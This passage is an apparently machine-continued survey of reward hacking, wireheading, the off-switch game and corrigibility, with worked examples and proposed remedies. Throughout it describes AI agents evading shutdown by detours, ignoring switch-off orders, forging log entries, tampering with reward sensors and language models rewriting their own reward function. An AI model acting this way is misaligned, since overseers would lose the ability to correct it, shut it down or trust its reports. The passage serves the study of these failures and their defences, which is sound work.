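Testing the learned reward on ordinary behaviour would probably not expose the problem. If the person's own habits lead to the tampered state once in a million steps, the average error on a record of those habits is 0.00001. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking around cases where a learned reward fits ordinary behaviour but gives bad results when maximised. For example, a learned reward can correlate well with the true one on typical human driving, and the policy that maximises it can still drive worse than the human.

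Poor planning can hide a bad reward. Suppose the assistant examines only some of the 1,000 states, picked at random, and chooses the one with the highest learned reward:

| States examined | Chance of finding the tampered state | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

More searching helps at first, because it finds better honest states, but later does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this pattern, named after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Language models can show it too. In experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), training on an imperfect learned reward sometimes raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did, at least for the first few passes through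 the data. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

Standard accuracy scores are a poor predictor of how well a learned reward will work in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), learned rewards that were more accurate on a public benchmark tended to produce worse language models. Accuracy on requests similar to those used in training predicted the results better. A designer needs to know how the learned reward behaves in the states that the optimised assistant will reach, but nobody has data from those states until the assistant reaches them.

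### Mistaking means for ends

In the house, the error was large and confined to one state, but a slight, systematic error can do as much damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. If health is her reason, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, while one that mistook vegetables for her goal would cook more of them. In the paper's terms, the second assistant conflates the reward of a state with its value, which is the total reward someone can expect from that state onwards.

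The main example has three states. An agent in the common state earns 0 per step. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which earns a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the common state. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

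Now let the learned reward be right except that it gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1. Staying there seems to earn 5 per step, while the round trip seems to earn only $105/102 \approx 1.03$. The agent stays. To measure how much conflation this takes, Marklund and colleagues write the learned reward, up to a change of scale or a constant, as

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of just over 0.02 is enough. They prove that however small a $\beta$ one picks, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

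Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids this harm because it subtracts the reward when progress is undone. By contrast, an assistant rewarded for every minute the kettle is hot might keep it hot and never make the tea.

Common ways of learning from comparisons can produce this error because they assume that people judge a short clip of behaviour by the rewards in it, when people also care about where the clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant even with unlimited data, so reward and value are completely conflated.

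There is less evidence from trained systems. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, which might have a patient repeatedly resist the compulsion for one minute, because a cured patient would bring it no further reward. They concede that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. The danger requires a large reward that the agent cannot collect often and a promising but unpleasant state where it can stay, and many worthwhile projects seem to have both.

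The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) suggest two remedies. One is to model people's choices as depending on both reward and expected future reward, and to learn the two separately. The other is to keep learning while acting. For example, the genie who granted King Midas's wish could have asked whether Midas wanted his food turned to gold too. Asking helps only if the assistant will act differently when the answer is no.

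### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when an assistant would accept being switched off. Suppose the household assistant is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. It can throw them out at once, bypassing its off switch; propose the idea and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Throwing out the papers is worth 10 if they are rubbish, which has probability 0.9, and −20 if the person needs them, which has probability 0.1.

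Acting at once is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$. If the assistant waits and the person never makes mistakes, the good clear-out goes ahead and the bad one does not, which is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $p$ in either case, waiting is worth

$$0.9(1-p) \times 10 - 0.1p \times 20 = 9 - 11p$$

This is more than 7 only when $p$ is below $2/11$, or about 0.18. An assistant that knows the person is less reliable than that should not wait for permission, even though it is trying to serve the person's interests. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

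For a person who never errs, they prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is the result about free information again, with the off switch as the source of information. For a person who does err, they assume that the assistant's belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of waiting is then

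$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}^H$ is how steeply the person's probability of approving rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track what is good for them. The second term is the assistant's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

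The threshold of 0.18 assumes that the person errs equally often whatever the stakes. A Boltzmann-rational person errs less often when more is at stake. With $\alpha$ at about 0.134, such a person would stop 21% of the good clear-outs but approve only 6% of the bad ones, and waiting would be worth the same as acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows, without assuming the normal distribution or the Boltzmann formula, that the right choice depends on only five statistics for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes.

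### When the assistant has ruled out the bad case

So far the assistant's probability of 0.1 has been correct. Suppose instead that its prior excludes the possibility that the person needs the papers. Acting then seems to be worth 10 and waiting $10(1-p)$, so the assistant acts unless it thinks the person never errs. It would attribute any attempt to stop it to human error. But the person still needs the papers with probability 0.1, so acting is really worth 7. If the person errs only 1% of the time, waiting would be worth 8.89.

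A prior that merely understates the danger causes a milder version of the problem. If the assistant gives the bad case probability $b$, it waits only when

$$p < \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.01$, the person has to be wrong less than about 2% of the time before the assistant will consult them.

Bad inference can have the same effect as a bad prior. An assistant that starts with the right probabilities but keeps only the likeliest hypothesis will act as if the papers were certainly rubbish. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, an assistant without uncertainty will not defer, and warns against building assistants on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. Bad planning can also have this effect, because an assistant that looks only one step ahead sees that a proposal earns nothing by itself and skips it.

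In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) offers a more practical rule: designers who are in doubt should include too much in the robot's model rather than too little. A robot whose model omits something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be. Irrelevant extras make the robot more obedient, but it still does better than one that obeys blindly.

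Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the off switch is the assistant's only source of information. An assistant that could find out about the papers some other way might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### Faults that survive the obvious patches

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when the assistant's own code contains an error. There is a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. With probability 0.9 the programmers have given the assistant the right reward function. With probability 0.1 it has a sign error, so that it values the disastrous version of the risky plan at 54 instead of −50. The faulty assistant prefers the risky plan either way, and no recommendation from the person can change its mind. If everything else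 goes as well as possible, the average result is

$$0.45 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05$$

It would be better not to switch the assistant on at all.

Carey then tries several fixes. A shutdown command does not help if the assistant can choose whether to obey, because a faulty assistant sees no reason to. Hard-coding obedience works. The person orders the safe plan, a sound assistant carries it out, and a faulty one starts the risky plan and is shut down, for an average of 0.9. But if the assistant can take a route that avoids the point where the command applies, the faulty one takes it, because the person might otherwise shut it down.

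Rewarding the assistant for shutting down doesn't fix the design. A reward of 100 makes both sound and faulty assistants shut down every time, which is worth 0. A subtler scheme makes the assistant indifferent by giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. Tiny differences in reward then determine its behaviour. The faulty assistant accepts shutdown if the detour around the button lowers its reward by 0.01, and evades shutdown if the detour raises its reward by 0.01.

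None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the assistant reasons from correct probabilities. Carey objects that people want an off switch precisely for when something in the design has gone wrong, so the theorem is "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey would prefer a guarantee that depended on one small, verified part of the program. The games are artificial, and the one-in-ten chance of a sign error was chosen to make the arithmetic work. They show that uncertainty about the person's preferences doesn't protect against faults outside that uncertainty, but not how common such faults would be.

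*Should Robots be Obedient?* proposed a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys every order for a while, compares the orders with its model's predictions, and acts independently only if the predictions were good. Carey describes a robot whose model doesn't distinguish a better action from a worse one. In the household, the assistant would have such a model if its log recorded both regular and decaffeinated coffee as "coffee". It could predict every entry, pass the check, and serve the wrong coffee from then on.

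### What the assistant knows and the person doesn't

The off-switch game gives the person all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something the other doesn't. A person wants to delete some files, and their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant writes code for the job that suits only one of the two versions, and it can see which. All four combinations are equally likely:

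| The person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person can't tell from the question which kind of code it is. A person on version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a person on version 2.0 should agree. The average result is $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$. In the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is modern, so a person on version 1.0 refuses only the code that would crash their computer. The average rises to $(3 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$.

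A perfectly rational person and a perfectly aligned assistant are therefore better off if the assistant sometimes doesn't ask. If the assistant mistakes one kind of code for the other with probability $e$, and neither side changes its policy, the average is $7/4 - 2e$, which is still better than always asking as long as $e$ is below 0.375. This arrangement requires the person to understand what it means when the assistant doesn't ask.

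Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the person doesn't. Yet they also construct games in which giving the person more information, or the assistant less, makes the best assistant defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect. Better information of the kind they consider never lowers the reward that the best pair of policies can earn, so a designer who wants an assistant that always asks may have to give up some reward. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game agent will reliably accept shutdown, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown needlessly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to secure deference in an adapted version of the same game by changing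 what the assistant values.

### More rounds, and questions that take time

In the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave change three other assumptions of the off-switch game. The first is that the game lasts one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The assistant proposes the bad one and the person tells it to switch off. The assistant has now learned which action is bad, and if it stays on it can propose the other and earn up to 99 over the remaining rounds. The best assistant therefore ignores the order. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. An order to switch off then implies that no other action is worth trying either.

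They also doubt that people can judge long plans reliably. If people make more mistakes about complicated proposals, the assistant has more reason to overrule them. The suggested fix is to ask only about small, simple actions, but an assistant that asked before picking up every mug would be nearly useless. The third assumption, that asking has no downside, therefore matters. In the old papers example, asking gains $2 - 11p$, so if the person errs 5% of the time, the assistant should ask only when the loss from interrupting is less than 1.45.

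Commenters mostly accepted the examples but thought the emphasis should be elsewhere. One argued that human irrationality is manageable if the assistant knows exactly how the person is irrational, and that the real problem is a wrong model of the person. The same commenter did not trust the fix of using small actions, because people could approve every bit a computer sends over the internet without knowing what they had authorised. Someone replying for the post agreed and added that nobody knows how to choose the right scale for a question, since "make paperclips" can mean anything from running a factory to bending one piece of wire.

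Another comment connected this to Carey's faults. An assistant that has finished learning has no uncertainty, so it has no reason to defer. That may be fine if it has learned correctly. But if it is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it will interpret their request for chocolate as a bias against admitting that they love vanilla.

In Freedman and Gleave's cases, the assistants that broke the strict rule mostly paused or did nothing until they knew more, and did not go ahead with the plan the person had rejected. Freedman and Gleave draw a fairly hopeful conclusion from this and suggest treating willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree. That seems reasonable for assistants whose only fault is impatience with questions, but Carey's faulty assistant does go ahead with the rejected plan.

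### How well programs can play assistance games

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, tackles a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, each a plan for a house in Minecraft. A person builds the house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each block that either player correctly places or removes adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

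They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly without planning ahead. It has to learn what the person wants and how to help at the same time, and the shared reward also rises and falls with the person's own moves. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks by first predicting the plan and the person's next action, and then searching for a helpful move. Working with a simulated person on houses that had not come up in training, the assistants did as follows:

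| Assistant | House completed | Built by the assistant | Actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | – | 200 |
| PPO | 71.6% | 0.0% | 203 |
| PPO with extra tuning | 74.1% | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 27.0% | 158 |

The extra tuning included rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

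The choice of simulated person mattered as much as the algorithm. Models that only maximised reward built faster than real people and predicted their actions badly, while models trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted them well but built too slowly. The most useful model combined imitation with search. With that model as its partner, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house, compared with 3% for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

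Real people then built the same house several times, alone and with different helpers. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a wall was too tall and the person removed one block, AssistanceZero removed the rest of the row.

This is good evidence that approximate inference and planning can produce a helpful assistant, but the study tests few of the failures that matter for wireheading. Participants saw the plan as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted and their goal never changed. The assistant saw every block they placed and could not alter the record.

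### What a guarantee of near-optimal play covers

AssistanceZero comes with no proof of how close to optimal it is. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do prove such a bound, for a simpler game that repeats $T$ times. In each round the person has a preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They write assistance regret, the pair's shortfall from the best joint policy in hindsight, as

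$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best result that the players aim for, and is unrelated to how reliable the person is.

The algorithms achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a change of policy through a string of actions, the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

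No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 0.63 of the best possible result unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, which few computer scientists expect. The proof uses games in which the person's actions serve only as signals. With $k$ signals, the assistant can have at most $k$ different responses, each of which satisfies some set of preferences. Choosing the $k$ responses that together satisfy the most preferences is the maximum coverage problem, and reliably achieving more than 63% of the best coverage is known to be computationally hard. The limit holds even though both players want the same thing and neither is mistaken about the other's goals.

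A guarantee of 63% of the best policy's average score provides little assurance of safety. Suppose we rescale the rewards in the old papers example so that −20 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. Doing nothing then scores $2/3$. The best policy, with a person who never errs, averages about 0.97, and 63% of that is 0.61. An assistant that never did anything would meet the guarantee, and so would one that threw out every pile without asking, which averages 0.9.

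The proofs also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can change the preferences in response to what the players do, no learning algorithm can bring the average loss down to zero. With three preferences and two signals, the players lose at least $1/6$ per round compared with the best policies in hindsight. The guarantee doesn't cover people whose tastes an assistant has changed, even though they are not adversaries. It also assumes that the person follows a particular learning algorithm, which no ordinary user would.

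The assistant in this game sees every human action correctly, as in the original assistance game, but it also sees the reward after each round and learns by favouring responses that have scored well. The proofs assume that this score is the true reward. If one of the assistant's actions could change the reported score, the same algorithm would learn to use that action.

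## Remedies that remove the gain from tampering with evidence

A system that learns to favour actions that score highly will also favour tampering if tampering raises the score. Engineers can try to guard the score or redesign the system so that it gains nothing by tampering.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The "easy problem of wireheading" concerns an agent that predicts its reward signal and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Such an agent gains by seizing the signal, but would gain nothing from doing so if it judged each plan by its current reward function. The "hard problem" appears when the agent has to learn that function from people. Some part of the design must then define how much a person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate that part. Demski counts assistance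 games among the designs that avoid the easy problem but can still have the hard one.

### Forbidding actions that would predictably change the agent's beliefs

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, the chess player that preferred to lose predicted its signal with beliefs $B$, which allowed for a rigged sensor. But it interpreted the signal with beliefs $C$, which did not allow for rigging.

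Everitt and Hutter propose to let the agent take an action only if the two sets of beliefs agree about the signal. For every state $s$ that the action might lead to, and every signal $r$, the agent checks that

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Losing with the rigged sensor is now forbidden, because a signal of 1 has probability 1 under $B$ but only $\tfrac{1}{3}$ under $C$.

The proof that this removes the incentive takes two steps. Write $C(r \mid s, u)$ for the probability of signal $r$ if $u$ is the true reward function. Averaged over the signals the agent expects, its updated probability for $u$ is

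$$C(u) \sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\, C(r \mid s, u) = C(u) \sum_r C(r \mid s, u) = C(u)$$

The constraint makes $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ cancel, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. A permitted action therefore leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged on average. Putting this into the formula for the value of an action gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The agent now judges an action by how good the resulting state is, according to what it believed before acting, and the signal no longer enters into this judgment. By those beliefs, losing is worse than the neutral position, so the agent avoids losing.

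These steps don't require $r$ to be a reward, so they also work if $r$ is a log entry, although Everitt and Hutter leave that extension to later work. Suppose the household assistant has logged one coffee, the coffee has run out, and it considers forging ten entries of "made tea" so that tea looks like the right drink. It would assign ten teas in a row a probability of about 1.2% in an honest log and 100% in the forged one, so the constraint forbids the forgery.

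Everitt and Hutter checked the theorem in a toy model with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four kinds of sensor. One sensor worked, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always reported −3 and one always reported 3. The agent had ten candidate reward functions and could go to any state. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent could choose only states that passed the test, and under most settings all of these had a working sensor. Its designers picked out two states where the sensor worked, and the agent derived its prior over reward functions from the rewards it expected there, so it needed no list of faulty sensors.

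The theorem covers only one action followed by one signal. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend it to a sequence of actions, how to choose the prior in general, and how much protection remains if $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately. Approximate agreement matters because a real assistant's beliefs would rarely match exactly, and a strict test might then forbid every action.

The constraint also removes the motive for corruption, but it does not detect corruption. Suppose the household assistant starts with even odds between coffee and tea, so it expects each entry with probability 0.5. A program that swapped the two entries would pass the test, since each would still have probability 0.5. (Everitt and Hutter say that a similar swap passes in the chess game, but under their own definition, after a loss it would pass only if the odds were even, and their agent's odds are 2 to 1.) The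 assistant has no reason to install such a program, but if it installed one by accident, it would learn the opposite of what the person wants.

The proximal hypothesis is harder to deal with. The agent maximises $u(s)$, but the state $s$ includes the condition of the sensors, so a candidate function that values a rigged sensor gives the agent some reason to rig it. The test would still detect a crude forgery, such as a log that always reads "made coffee", but not one that recorded coffee and tea in the proportions the assistant already expected. Everitt and Hutter consider admitting only reward functions that ignore the sensors, or relying on the other functions to have very little weight. Before the household assistant starts to learn, someone would have to tell it which parts of the world are drinks and which are records of drinks.

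### Learning about a state from outside it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a state is only by being in it. The robot in the shower relies on a sensor that the shower has short-circuited, so it gets no evidence that the sensor is wrong. A 2017 paper on corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues proposes decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state receive reports about another. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless.

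They prove when this is enough. If at most $q$ states corrupt the reports an agent receives there, the agent can learn the true reward function as long as it can receive reports about every state either in a state it knows to be safe or in more than $2q$ states. With $q = 2$, five states are enough because three correct reports outnumber two corrupt ones. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret per step can shrink towards zero. The proof has the agent move at random until it has received all the reports, so its upper bound on the learning time is very loose. With ten states, three actions and journeys between states that take at most five steps on average, the bound is over a billion steps.

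The assistant in the dim kitchen does not meet the condition, because all its evidence about the person's preference came from the one corrupt state. With even one corrupt state, the assistant needs reports from three states, or from one safe state. Asking the person in a well-lit hall whether they like the kitchen dim would be enough. Everitt and colleagues expect assistance games to do better than ordinary reinforcement learning here, but to fall short in many settings, because a person's action mostly provides evidence about states that person can soon reach. Stories and supervisor evaluations would meet the condition more easily, because stories can describe any situation and a supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is safely in the laboratory.

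The proof depends on errors staying in a few states. If the assistant edits the file that holds the whole log, the log becomes unreliable in every room. The person's spoken answers would then help only if the assistant had not tampered with the microphone.

Decoupled feedback can provide evidence against the proximal hypothesis, because the person can say that a forged "made coffee" entry is worthless, which ordinary behaviour never shows. But the formal model assumes that the agent knows which state each report is about. A real report is just another sound or line of text, so Cohen's objection to labelled counterexamples still applies. The assistant could conclude that entries are good unless the person has said otherwise.

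### Scoring one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. The score affects only the agent's probability of choosing the action it asked about.

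Suppose the supervisor scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the score the agent receives. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that tampers half the time receives the extra 10 half the time, whichever action it asks about, so the average score is $1 + 5 = 6$ for working and $0 + 5 = 5$ for tampering. The average score for working is 1 higher however often the agent tampers.

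This remedy works only if tampering raises every score by the same amount. If it raised only the scores for tampering, the average scores would be 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent would learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues concede that many realistic kinds of corruption break this assumption. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action's long-term consequences, because the agent considers only the next score.

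They tested the method in a simulated building where an agent collects apples. Two blocks stored the agent's feedback as the distance between them, and the agent could push or throw the blocks. After training, the agents did as follows:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
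| Supervisor scores the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor scores a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from making the agent consider only the next score, since it then had no reason to set up chances to tamper later. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate from 18% to 6%. An agent with a secure reward had the same 6% rate, presumably because it disturbed the blocks by accident. A decoupled agent trained with a different method, Q-learning, still tampered in 12% of episodes. The supervisor in all these tests was a program that had learned the task from true rewards, so the results don't show how well human supervisors would do.

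The penalty failed even though the detector was very accurate on an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time. More recent work with language models also suggests that training against tampering is unreliable. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models practised on tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but neither retraining them not to game the tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review cautions that such training conditions may not arise naturally.

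Changing the source of the reward seems more promising. Africa and Ting's language models inflated their grades much less when the grades did not determine their reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tried several fixes that left the reward signal unchanged. They turned older safety tests into text games, including one where an agent waters tomatoes but can also make dry ones look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The prompt did not state the goal, so confusion may explain part of the gap. Such gaps widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in other games. Neither prompting the models to explore nor crediting individual actions more precisely closed the gaps, but they did not test decoupling.

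### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on reward tampering, analyse a direct solution to the easy problem, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent stores a reward function, $\Theta_t$ at time $t$, which tampering or correction may later change. An ordinary reinforcement learner that is planning at time $k$ adds up

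$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

so it scores each future state $S_t$ by whatever function will be in force by then. The alternative design scores every future state by the present function:

$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Suppose the household assistant keeps its reward function in a file that gives coffee 2 and tea 1. An ordinary learner would gain by editing the file so that every drink scored 100. Under the alternative design, the assistant would gain nothing from the edit, because it would judge the plan by the file as it stood before the edit, which gives each drink at most 2.

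But suppose the file is wrong, and the person wants to correct it so that tea scores 2 and coffee 1. An assistant that foresees itself obeying the new file expects to serve tea for the next 100 mornings, which would score 100 under the present file, compared with 200 for coffee. It therefore has a reason to avoid the person. Everitt and colleagues describe a version without this problem, which plans as if it would follow the present file forever. It has no reason to avoid or seek the correction, and it obeys the new file once the correction arrives.

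This version can still be short-sighted. It might throw out all the tea to make room for coffee just before learning that the person wants tea. It also removes the gain from tampering only if the file affects the world solely through the assistant's actions. If visitors read the file to decide whether to trust the assistant, the assistant could gain by editing it to make a good impression.

The design protects the reward function but not the observations it scores. If the file rewards the sight of coffee, the assistant could tape a picture of a full cup to the camera. Everitt and colleagues, following Hibbard, suggest scoring the assistant's beliefs about the kitchen instead of the camera image. An assistant that had taped up a picture would know there was no coffee behind it. The reward function would have to interpret the assistant's beliefs correctly, which might be difficult if they exist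 only as the internal state of a neural network.

None of this helps if the file already contains the proximal hypothesis, $R_L$, which values log entries. An assistant that judged every plan by $R_L$ would forge entries as long as $R_L$ remained in the file.

### Keeping the goal out of the assistant's reach

Everitt and colleagues also analyse designs with uninfluenceable learning, in which facts outside the agent's control determine the right reward function. The assistance game is one such design, and they examine it with a causal diagram, where an arrow from one thing to another means the first can affect the second.

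In a diagram of the household, arrows run from the person's preferences to the log entries and the rewards. Arrows also run from the assistant's actions to the later state of the kitchen, and from there to the rewards and the log. A log entry has arrows only to the assistant's later actions, because the assistant can read it. An entry can therefore affect rewards only through those actions, so it is useful only for the information it carries. An entry that the assistant knows it forged carries no information about what the person wants. Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

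The conclusion depends on which arrows are missing from the diagram. If the person reads the log before going shopping, there is an arrow from the log to the kitchen, and the assistant might write "made coffee" to get more coffee into the house. The proximal hypothesis would add an arrow from the log to the reward. Everitt and colleagues assume that this arrow does not exist, which means the designers have already rejected $R_L$ and the diagram gives the assistant no grounds for rejecting it itself.

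Even without those arrows, the assistant still gains from information and could get it in unwelcome ways, such as by interrogating the person. The assistant also needs a formula for how likely each entry is under each preference. It can't learn this formula from experience because it never observes the preferences. The Boltzmann formula doesn't cover entries the assistant has forged, because it describes people's choices.

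Armstrong and colleagues describe a design that doesn't need this formula. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour can write its own and put it there. If the agent must instead maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if it had never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The household assistant would likewise aim for the preferences the log would have revealed if the assistant had stayed off. It would have to predict that hypothetical log from what it knows about the person, so forging entries in the real log would not help.

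The comparison agent in the grid with two parents worked this way. Its imagined default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defined the right career. If its designers had chosen a default that led to the father, his answer would have been the right one. They also had to define "asking" and "parent" in advance, much as the household's designers have to define what counts as the person making coffee. The agent may also ignore genuine corrections, because a person who says "stop putting sugar in my tea" would not have said so if the assistant had stayed off.

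### Giving the assistant a model of its log

An assistance game can allow for forged or mistaken entries if the designer adds the recording equipment to the model. Let $c$ be the condition of the log, such as working or stuck. The probability of an entry $e$ from a person with preference $\theta$ is then

$$P(e \mid \theta, c) = \sum_{a^H} P(e \mid a^H, c)\, P(a^H \mid \theta)$$

The last factor is the human model, and the one before it describes the camera, the software and the log. If the assistant has forged the entry, $P(e \mid a^H, c)$ is 1 whatever the person did, so the assistant learns nothing from the entry. This is a simple case of the observation rule in Emmons and colleagues' version of the game.

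The model can also make the assistant suspicious of its log. Suppose it starts with even odds between coffee and tea, takes $\alpha$ to be 1, and gives a probability of 1% to the log being stuck on "made coffee". An unbroken run of coffee entries has the following effect:

| Coffee entries in a row | Probability that the person prefers coffee | Probability that the log is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
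| 10 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.50 | over 0.99 |

An assistant that trusted the log completely would be over 99.99% sure that the person prefers coffee after ten entries. The suspicion of the log comes from the human model, which predicts tea on 27% of mornings, so thirty coffees in a row look like a fault. But someone who never drinks tea would leave exactly the same log, and the assistant would return to even odds about that person's preference, despite how clear it is. The designer therefore has to get both the human model and the equipment model right. Everitt and Hutter doubted that designers could often specify even the equipment model.

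With a correct model, the assistant would know that a forged entry was not evidence of a drink, but this matters only if its goal is the drink. If $R_L$ were its reward function, the assistant could know that it had forged an entry and still count the entry as a success.

### Labels that always fit

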